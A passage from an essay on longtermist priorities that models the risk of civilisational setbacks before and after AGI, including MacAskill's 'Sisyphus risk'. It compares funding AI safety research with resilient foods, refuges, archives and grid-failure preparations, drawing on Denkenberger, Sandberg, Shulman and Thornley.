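With r at 94%, the risk from AI at 10% for every society and k at 1, L is 6% if d is zero. A later society would probably have a higher risk of a setback than the present one, because it might have to live through the whole nuclear age, and the present society has already got through eighty years of it. A risk of 0.1% a year over 105 years would make d about 10%, which raises L only to 6.6%. L is 7.4% if d is 20%, and 11% if d is 50%.

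Further collapses make little difference unless later societies are very fragile. Survivors usually recover from those collapses too, so each one mostly adds another small chance of never recovering. Values like 0.44 or 0.56 would also require later societies to have a much higher risk of extinction, a much lower chance of recovering each time, or much worse outcomes with AGI.

### Setbacks after superintelligence

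In 2025, MacAskill posted a work-in-progress draft about setbacks that happen after humanity has built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and survived. He defines a catastrophic setback as one that returns civilisation to the technology level of at least a hundred years earlier. If such a setback destroyed the aligned AI, people would have to redevelop it and face the alignment problem again. He calls this added danger Sisyphus risk, after the man in Greek myth who had to keep rolling the same boulder uphill.

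In his notation, p is the probability of an existential catastrophe during one passage through the time of perils, and q is the probability of a setback after humanity has got through. If the second passage is as dangerous as the first and there is at most one setback, humanity can fail in two ways. It can fail the first time, with probability p. Or it can survive, with probability 1−p, suffer a setback, with probability q, and then fail the rerun, with probability p. The total is

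p + (1−p)·q·p

MacAskill uses the estimate from *The Precipice* that existential risk this century is about one in six, or 17%, and supposes that q is 10%. The added risk is 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which brings the total to 18.4%.

If setbacks can happen again and again, each rerun carries the same eventual risk as the first attempt. Call that eventual risk E. Then E = p + (1−p)·q·E, which rearranges to

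E = p / (1 − (1−p)q)

The expected number of passages through the time of perils is 1/(1 − (1−p)q).

| q, with p = 17% | Total risk with one setback at most | Total risk with unlimited setbacks | Expected number of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 24.1% | 29.1% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 29.7% | 67.2% | 4.0 |

If the chance of a setback is 10%, allowing more than one makes almost no difference. At 90%, humanity keeps returning to the time of perils and probably fails eventually, but nobody in the discussion defended a figure that high.

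These formulas assume that survivors always recover. MacAskill thinks recovery is very likely, but if survivors have a 5% chance of never recovering, the total for q = 10% rises from 18.5% to 18.9%. That increase is nearly a quarter as large as the rerun risk, so even a small chance of permanent collapse is worth including.

Reruns make the biggest proportional difference to dangers that rarely kill everyone. *The Precipice* puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that a nuclear war after AGI sets civilisation back, and the rerun has a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, this would add 0.5 percentage points. The total risk would then be about 0.6%, six times the direct risk. For engineered pandemics, a 10% chance of a setback would add one percentage point to a direct risk of about 3.3%, which is a smaller proportional increase because the direct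 risk is already higher.

All of this depends on q, which MacAskill set at 10% for illustration. He suggests that AI might make pathogens easier to design before it makes people safe from them, that an arms race might leave countries with far larger nuclear arsenals, or that people might defeat an attempted AI takeover only after a very destructive fight. He also imagines a slow decline, in which a frightened public bans advanced AI while birth rates keep falling, until there are too few people to run complex industries. One reader doubted this last case, because groups with more children would gradually replace those with fewer.

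An aligned superintelligence might prevent all of these disasters. MacAskill replies that for the first few decades several rival powers might control such systems, and none of them might have the authority to protect everybody. Another reader thought 10% was too high because robots don't catch diseases or need farms, and a few surviving AI systems could hold expert knowledge of nearly every field. With their help, survivors of a pandemic might never fall back a hundred years. This objection seems strong for a pandemic if capable robots arrive soon after AGI, but it is weaker for a nuclear war, which could destroy data centres and power stations as well as people.

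Several readers pointed out that a hundred years is also an imperfect threshold. A setback forces a rerun only if it takes humanity back to a time before it had solved alignment. A war that set technology back ten years could do this if it came five years after the first aligned superintelligence, but a hundred-year setback two centuries after that superintelligence would not.

### Before AGI, a setback postpones the danger

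A setback before AGI doesn't have this effect on the risk from AI. Humanity hasn't yet survived the transition, so there is no success to lose and no second attempt to add. If survivors always recover, the total risk from AI with a pre-AGI setback of probability c is

(1−c)·a + c·b

If the original society and the one rebuilt after a collapse each face a 10% risk from the transition to AGI, the total risk is 10%, whatever the probability c of a collapse before AGI. The collapse only delays the transition. If there is instead a 10% chance of a setback after AGI, the total risk rises to 10.9%, because humanity sometimes has to go through the transition twice.

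A setback before AGI can still prolong or repeat humanity's exposure to nuclear and biological weapons. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a return to the technology of 1949 lowered the chance of long-term survival by only about 4%, because the risk humanity has already survived is small compared with the risk still to come.

A setback therefore destroys more expected value as humanity gets through more of the danger. Ord gives an example in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*. If the transition to superintelligence carries a 10% existential risk and V is the expected value of the world afterwards, the world is worth 0.90V today and V once the transition is over, so there is more to lose after it. Ord says the effect isn't huge with these numbers but is large enough to take into account.

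The effect is much larger when the risk from AI is higher. The table assumes that survivors of a setback always have a 94% chance of recovery and still face the whole risk from AI. "Halfway through" means that humanity has as much of that risk behind it as ahead of it.

| When the setback happens | Loss if AI risk is 10% | Loss if AI risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of the AI risk has passed | 0.054V | 0.03V |
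| Halfway through | 0.10V | 0.24V |
| After all of it has passed | 0.154V | 0.53V |

A setback just after the transition to AGI reduces the future's expected value by about three times as much as one before it if AI risk is 10%, and by about eighteen times as much if AI risk is 50%. Higher AI risk makes a setback before AGI less harmful, because there is less expected value to lose, but makes one after AGI more harmful, because survivors have to repeat a transition they were lucky to get through once. MacAskill's arguments for taking setbacks more seriously therefore can't simply be applied to a war next year, before AGI.

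The formulas also treat alignment as either solved or unsolved, which MacAskill acknowledged is a simplification. If researchers had solved half the problem, a catastrophe that erased their work would still do much of the harm he describes. The harm also depends on how much alignment knowledge the survivors keep.

Some policies could lower q but raise c. MacAskill thinks q would be lower if a single broadly trusted coalition controlled the leading AI systems, since fewer states could start a global war. But one reader replied that rivals with nuclear weapons might attack to stop any coalition, even a well-intentioned one, from gaining that much control. They would attack before the coalition had secured its position, and perhaps before AGI.

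### When the risk is uncertain but not a matter of chance

MacAskill's formula also implicitly assumes that humanity's chances before and after a setback are independent, like two tosses of a fair coin. One of his readers contrasted this with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when nobody knows which. The first toss is just as uncertain, but every later toss must give the same result. Alignment might be like the second coin. If a certain method either works on superintelligence or doesn't, and humanity survives because it works, the same method should work again after a setback.

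Ord called this a key point and added that many cases lie in between. A 10% probability of catastrophe may be an average over several possibilities, some in which the chance of failure is very low and others in which it is high. For any one value of p, the probability that humanity survives, suffers a setback and then fails is q·p(1−p). Someone who is unsure of p has to average this over the possible values, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

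Rerun risk = q·E[p(1−p)]

Here E[…] means the average. In every row of the next table, the average risk on the first attempt is 10%.

| Belief about the chance of failure, p | Rerun risk | Chance of failing the rerun, given survival the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10% | 0.09q | 10% |
| Equally likely to be 0% or 20% | 0.08q | 8.9% |
| 90% likely to be 1%, 10% likely to be 91% | 0.017q | 1.9% |
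| 90% likely to be 0%, 10% likely to be 100% | 0 | 0% |

The rerun risk shrinks as the possible values of p move further apart, because surviving is evidence that p was low. Moderate uncertainty, as in the second row, lowers the risk only slightly. The objection is serious only for people who think that alignment is probably either easy or close to impossible. The earlier example, in which half of a 10% risk came from the possibility that alignment is too hard for anyone, falls in between. A society that had survived once would know that alignment wasn't too hard, so its rerun risk would be about 5%.

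MacAskill agreed that this lowers the rerun risk from AI. But he argued that it also lowers the value of working on AI risk today, because research can't change the outcome if alignment is certain to succeed or certain to fail. A reader replied that these two cases are still very different. If AI takeover is very unlikely and nobody can change that, the future is probably worth a great deal, and other catastrophes become the main threat to it. That seems right, so setbacks can still matter when the rerun risk is low, because they could prevent recovery or damage the values of a future that AI would not have destroyed.

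MacAskill also thinks chance plays a larger role in pandemics than in alignment. Whether a terrorist group succeeds in releasing a pathogen depends on who joins it, what goes wrong and who notices, all of which could differ on a second attempt. Survival would therefore lower our estimate of biological risk less than our estimate of AI risk.

The same correction applies to the Markov chains. If someone is unsure about the odds, it is better to work through the chain once for each set of odds and then average the results, because putting average odds into the calculator treats all uncertainty as chance. With q at 50% and unlimited setbacks, a fixed p of 10% gives an eventual risk of 18.2%. Averaging the results for p = 0% and p = 20% gives 16.7%, and averaging over the beliefs in the third row of the table gives 11.3%.

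For AI risk before AGI, the distinction makes no difference if both societies face the same odds. The average risk is 10% in either case. Nobody has yet survived the transition to AGI, so there is no evidence from a first attempt. A later society would find alignment as easy or as impossible as we would, so a setback would only delay the outcome.

It does matter for large-scale nuclear war, which humanity has avoided for about eighty years. Suppose that someone in 1945 thought the annual risk was equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. They would have put the chance of a war within eighty years at 44%. Eighty years without one would have been 92% likely at the lower rate and only 20% likely at the higher rate, so the lower rate now looks about 82% likely. The chance of a war in the next eighty years, under similar conditions, is then about 21%, down from 44%. But survivors of a global collapse would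 have different governments, rivalries and weapons, so the absence of such a war since 1945 would be much weaker evidence about their risk of nuclear war.

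## What this means for choosing between AI safety and catastrophe work

By most estimates so far, AI puts much more of the long-term future at risk than a war or pandemic that leaves survivors. A funder could accept this and still give the next dollar to catastrophe work, because the best choice depends on how much each event would destroy, how much a dollar would reduce its probability or harm, and how much others already spend on it.

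Extra money usually does less good in a field that already has more funding, because people usually take the best opportunities first. A common assumption is that every doubling of a field's budget removes the same share of its problem. An extra $1 million doubles the budget of a field that has spent $1 million, but adds only 0.1% to the budget of one that has spent $1 billion. Under this assumption, the money can do more good in the neglected field even if its problem is hundreds of times smaller.

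### Percentage points or proportions

In the draft on setbacks after superintelligence, MacAskill asked whether it would be better to lower p, the existential risk in one passage through the time of perils, or q, the chance of a setback afterwards. If setbacks can happen repeatedly, the eventual risk is p/(1−(1−p)q). Differentiating this shows how much more a small cut in p is worth than an equally small cut in q:

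(1−q) / [p(1−p)]

If p and q are both 10%, reducing p by one percentage point is worth ten times as much as reducing q by one point. If both are 50%, it is worth twice as much. Reducing p is worth more because humanity faces p on every passage, while q matters only because it can cause another passage.

One of MacAskill's readers doubted that the comparison should assume equal percentage-point cuts in risk. A system for deflecting asteroids might remove a fixed number of percentage points, but doubling the money for alignment research seems more likely to remove a fixed fraction of the risk. If the same effort cuts p and q by the same fraction, the advantage of working on p is (1−q)/[q(1−p)].

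| p | q | Advantage of p, equal points | Advantage of p, equal fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 10% | 3.6 | 18 |
| 10% | 1% | 11 | 110 |

It makes no difference whether we measure risk reduction in percentage points or as a fraction of each risk when the two risks are equal, as they are in MacAskill's two examples. It matters a lot when one risk is much smaller than the other, as is the case before AGI. Suppose the existential risk from AI is 10%, the chance of a setback in the next 25 years is 2.5%, and a setback is 6% as bad as extinction. Reducing the AI risk by one percentage point is then worth about 18 times as much as reducing the setback risk by one percentage point. Reducing the AI risk by a tenth is worth about 72 times as much as reducing the setback risk by a tenth, or about 600 times as much if AGI is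 only three years away.

For most of this work, it seems fairer to compare equal proportional cuts in risk than equal percentage-point cuts, since a 0.3% risk can't fall by a whole percentage point. By that measure, catastrophe work matches AI safety work only if the same proportional cut costs at most 1/72 as much. That is possible, because some kinds of catastrophe work have had almost no funding.

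### The resilient foods study

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) is the main attempt to include costs. It compares how much the same amount of money would improve the long-term future if spent on research and planning for resilient foods or on AGI safety. Resilient foods are those people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Seaweed and crops in simple tropical greenhouses might also grow in the weak sunlight of a nuclear winter.

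It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range of plausible values, calculates the result, and repeats this up to 32,000 times. Separate parts of the model estimate the benefit of a dollar spent on food and of a dollar spent on AI safety.

The inputs for food come in two sets. David Denkenberger chose some of the first set and took the rest from a survey of global catastrophe researchers. Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, supplied the second. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

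| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $26–190 million | $10–100 million |
| Years for which the preparations stay useful | 5–50 | 30–150 |
| Annual chance of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.006–2% | 0.02–1.5% |
| Long-run potential lost in such a war | 1–90% | 5–10% |
| Share of that loss the preparations would prevent | 3–90% | 10–50% |
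| Annual chance of a sudden 10% fall in world food production | 1–8% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Long-run potential lost in such a shortfall | 0.03–40% | 0.001–0.1% |

The two versions differ most on long-run harm. The survey respondents estimated, on average, that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42% of humanity's long-run potential, while Sandberg estimated 7%. For a 10% food shortfall, the estimates were 13% and 0.03%, respectively.

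Both versions favour food. In the next table, confidence is the share of runs in which a dollar spent on food did more good than a dollar spent on AI safety. The ratio compares the average benefit of a dollar spent on each.

| Spending on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 400 times as good, 98% confidence | 100 times as good, 99% confidence |
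| The first $100 million, on average | 20 times, 92% | 10 times, 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times, 84% | 3 or 4 times, 93% |

(A preprint gave slightly higher confidence, including 86% and 99% in the survey version where the published paper has 84% and 98%.)

In Sandberg's version, the result holds even if a nuclear war would destroy only 7% of humanity's potential, far less than extinction would, because the preparations look so cheap. On Sandberg's averages, the annual chance of war is about 0.5%, and the preparations would last about 75 years and prevent 20% of the loss. Multiplying these figures by the 7% loss gives a gain of about 0.5% of humanity's potential for $40 million.

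The model assumes about a 5% existential risk from AI and a field of 500 AI safety researchers by the time of AGI. Doubling their total work would prevent 3% of these catastrophes. Each extra researcher costs $6 million over a career and, by attracting others, eventually adds 2.3 people to the field. With a small adjustment for diminishing returns, these averages imply that spending $1 billion on AI safety gains about 0.17% of humanity's potential. The same $40 million would gain only 0.007%, so food is about 75 times as good. The simulation's ratio is only ten, apparently because AI safety research is extremely productive in a few runs, which raises its average gain.

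### What the evaluators thought

The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, asked three people to assess *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. They gave it overall ratings of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. Anca Hanea, a specialist in decisions under uncertainty, gave the 80 and found most of the modelling choices reasonable, though the paper didn't explain many of them. The political scientist Scott Janzwood, who gave the 65, thought its comparison was an important contribution but did not feel qualified to judge the methods.

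The lowest rating came from Alex Bates, who has worked on cost-effectiveness analysis for ten years. In *Evaluation 1*, Bates (2023) found it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could prevent so much of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. To Bates, the model seemed to include no money for spreading the knowledge or supplying raw materials, and to assume that food distribution would survive the war. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the figure covered only research and planning before the disaster, but they agreed that it was probably too low and said they had since raised it. If the true cost were ten times as high, the average advantages of the first $100 million would fall from 20 to about 2 and from 10 to about 1.

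Bates also objected to the survey. Only 8 of the 32 researchers replied, of whom four were affiliates of ALLFED, Denkenberger's organisation, and two had co-written the study. Sandberg's version was in effect a survey of one person, who was also an author. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that Sandberg had not seen the other set of inputs. Janzwood noted that three of the four authors had ties to ALLFED, which could benefit financially if funders accepted their conclusion, but thought such self-advocacy was common and that they had disclosed it adequately. People who know a neglected subject well often work on it, so the conflict doesn't discredit the study, but it makes outside estimates of the inputs more valuable.

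Bates also wanted the study to compare each cause with doing no additional work on it, because a mediocre case for food could look excellent next to an unusually weak case for AI safety. Bates questioned whether the first dollar would achieve anything, since a partly developed food can't feed people. Denkenberger and colleagues answered that some early research is cheap and makes later success more likely. That seems right for planning, because telling governments which foods to try costs little and could help even if nobody builds a pilot factory.

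Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods because of this paper alone. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they had wanted to attract more money to food, not to take it from AI safety.

### Do the inputs still hold?

Denkenberger and colleagues wrote when GPT-3 was a leading example of general AI. They considered AI risk over a century. They assumed that preparations for a food crisis would last about 20 years in the survey version and 75 in Sandberg's. They acknowledged that AGI would cut the benefits short, because it would either destroy humanity or provide much better ways to survive if agriculture failed. If AGI arrives in three years, Sandberg's version overstates the benefit by a factor of about 25.

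The nuclear risk also looks high. Both versions use an annual chance of 0.5% to 0.6% for a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, even though the survey version counts only wars that begin by mistake. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 0.05% to 0.12% for any nuclear war that killed over a tenth of humanity. But the AI risk of about 5% may be too low. Ord estimates 10%, and Hubinger puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above that.

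The next table starts from Sandberg's averages, which make food 75 times as good as AI safety. Each row changes one more input and keeps the changes above it. A figure below 1 means AI safety is the better use of the money.

| Change | Advantage of food if AGI is 25 years away | If AGI is three years away |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits end when AGI arrives | 25 | 3 |
| Annual risk of nuclear war is 0.1% | 5 | 0.6 |
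| Existential risk from AI is 10% | 3 | 0.3 |
| Food preparations cost ten times as much | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| AI safety has 5,000 researchers instead of 500 | 3 | 0.3 |

The last row matters because, in the model, the value of each new researcher depends on the size of the field. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that AI safety received about $10 million a year when they wrote, and they assumed that spending would eventually reach $3 billion. The leading AI companies now employ safety researchers, and counting them could change the answer severalfold. Some of these researchers' work also improves their companies' products and would happen without any donations.

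Shorter timelines also affect the cost of AI safety. A researcher who joins the field three years before AGI has little time to attract others, so the figure of 2.3 should fall towards 1. But three years of work cost far less than a whole career. These changes partly cancel out, and neither restores the study's original ratios.

The table compares averages over a whole food programme. In Sandberg's version, the next dollar does about ten times as much good as the average dollar, because the field has had so little money. That would raise the 0.3 in the last row to 3. Even with AGI three years away, the first few million dollars for food plans could do more good than the same amount spent on more AI safety research, although a programme costing hundreds of millions probably wouldn't.

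### Losing electricity and industry

A companion study, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), applies a similar model to disasters that disable electricity and industry without blocking sunlight. A solar storm, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere or a coordinated cyberattack could shut down power grids over a large area. So could a pandemic, if too many workers fell ill or stayed home. Power stations would shut down as supply and demand became unbalanced, and water, fuel and telephone services would fail soon afterwards.

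Protecting the American grid from solar storms and nuclear pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, and protecting the world's grids about $100 billion. The study looks at cheaper preparations for living without industry, including a network of shortwave radios that can survive a pulse, plans for moving people from cities to farms, ships converted to sail, and fertiliser made from the ash of wood in landfills. Preindustrial farming could in principle grow enough food for everyone, but distributing it without fuel would be hard.

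The first set of inputs came partly from a poll at a 2018 conference for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do the most good. With these inputs, preparation beat AI safety in 88% of runs for the 30 millionth dollar and in over 99% for the next dollar spent now. With Sandberg's inputs, the figures were 50% and 99%, so after a few tens of millions of dollars, the two were about equally likely to be the better use of money. In a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Denkenberger and colleagues said that AI safety was more important overall and should receive more money in total.

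The same doubts about costs and timelines apply here, but the subject may be more important than the confidence figures indicate. The chance of recovery depends heavily on whether industry keeps running somewhere. Radios and emergency food could keep engineers alive and in contact while they repaired the grid, though they would not keep a chip factory open. If these preparations kept some collapses regional instead of worldwide, they would help survivors keep their institutions and alignment research as well as their technology.

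### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

A large government can afford both AI safety and catastrophe work, though a charity may have to choose between them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend much more on each even if future generations don't count.

They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. They treat each as a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. Together, these risks imply about a 1.85% chance of such a catastrophe per decade. Over the same period, the average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

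Shulman and Thornley list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and that they think would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. These include better protective equipment, vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance.

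Shulman and Thornley's calculation is deliberately cautious. If a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, cutting its risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death is $7 million, so the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive today.

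The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is their judgement and not a measurement. On these cautious assumptions, the programme pays for itself if it lowers the risk by at least 0.062 points. Their best guess is that it would lower the risk by 0.5 points, and they leave out the benefits to other countries and the smaller disasters that the same measures would prevent. Nearly all the money would go to biosecurity. Nuclear and AI work would each get up to $10 billion, so each would need to prevent far less to be worthwhile.

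This argument holds despite most of the uncertainty about setbacks. It doesn't depend on whether survivors would recover, or whether a later society would handle AGI better than the present one.

Nuclear work ranks higher in a cost-benefit analysis than on a list of longtermist priorities, because Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is fifty times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by such a war. Shulman and Thornley note that a full-scale war might also damage the societies that shape the future. If so, the gap between the two rankings is smaller than Ord's figures suggest.

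They want longtermists to ask governments only for policies that pass a cost-benefit test, with the benefits including whatever citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. They think a policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. Ord doesn't think the longtermist argument goes too far. He thinks many moral views would regard it as especially bad for one generation to end humanity, and worth a great deal of extra effort to avoid.

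### Refuges, archives and savings

Refuges are the main exception to this agreement between present and future interests. These are well-stocked shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and help to rebuild. They would save only a small share of the people alive today, so they do poorly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

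Refuges look like an expensive way to prepare for a pre-AGI setback. Some people would almost certainly survive without them, so the main use of refuges would be to preserve skills and equipment. Suppose they raised the chance of recovery from a worldwide collapse by two percentage points. If a fifth of setbacks cause such a collapse and the chance of a setback is 2.5%, the gain is about 0.009% of V. By the averages in the resilient foods study, spending about $50 million on AI safety would gain as much.

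Refuges could be worth much more against a pathogen that would otherwise kill everyone. Estimates of this risk differ enormously. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 3% over a century, while the superforecasters put the chance that one causes extinction by 2100 at 0.01%. If refuges prevented a tenth of these catastrophes, they would save 0.3% of the future on Ord's figure and 0.001% on the superforecasters'. A modest refuge with its own air supply and a rotating crew might be a sensible hedge, but a large programme is justified only if the risk is close to Ord's estimate.

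Printed archives are much cheaper. MacAskill suggests storing the main ideas in alignment, along with general scientific knowledge, on acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal in several places. People can read these with simple tools, and paper and microfilm can last for centuries. One reader wondered whether printing AI safety papers was a stupid idea, and MacAskill replied that it might do a lot of good for very little money. Another reader doubted that survivors would ever fail for lack of such information, since the world is already full of books.

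An archive could be worth its cost even if it helped only a little. Suppose it would lower the later society's AI risk by one percentage point after a worldwide collapse and make no difference after milder setbacks. Using the same probabilities as for refuges, the gain is about 0.0045% of V, about as much as spending $26 million on AI safety would achieve. If AGI is three years away, the equivalent spending falls to about $3 million, which should still cover a large amount of printing. The archive should concentrate on safety rather than on how to build powerful AI.

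MacAskill also sees a reason to save some money for later. If serious risks remain after AGI, donors will still have useful things to fund and will know more about which risks matter. But a reader pointed out that aligned AGI would probably create enormous wealth, making today's savings a tiny share of the money available, and that a collapse could destroy the savings. Money in an endowment also does nothing to prevent a setback before AGI. For resilient foods, Denkenberger and colleagues instead recommend spending most of the money within a few years, because the catastrophe could happen at any time and experts in the relevant technologies already exist.

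### If AGI is only a few years away

Short timelines favour measures that work quickly. AI safety research is still the first priority for most longtermist money, because the AI risk is just as large and other disasters have less time to happen first. The best catastrophe measures may be those that prevent a war over AGI, because AGI arriving sooner does little to reduce that danger. Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments take missiles off hair-trigger alert, promise to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, and agree not to launch cyberattacks on those systems. An agreement to slow the race to build AGI could lower the risk from AI as well as the risk of war.

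Some food work could also be ready in time. A small team could write plans for converting factories, decide which crops and foods to try first, and make sure officials in the main food-producing countries know about the plans. A possible drawback is that governments might build more nuclear weapons if they thought everyone could eat after a war. Mikhail Gorbachev cited the threat of nuclear winter as one reason for cutting the Soviet arsenal. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that this effect would cancel about 4% of the benefit in the survey version and 0.4% in Sandberg's, too little to change the case for planning.

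Protecting the world's power grids and building large refuges would probably take too long to help before AGI. They could still be useful afterwards, as could food plans, if superintelligence doesn't quickly make everyone safe. With a 10% risk from AI, a setback just after the transition to AGI reduces the expected value of the long-term future by about three times as much as one before it. If the risk of nuclear war stayed the same for ten years after AGI, food plans that still worked throughout that time would be worth roughly ten times as much as plans that became useless after three years. An aligned superintelligence that could prevent the war, or feed everyone through the nuclear winter that followed, would remove most of that extra value.
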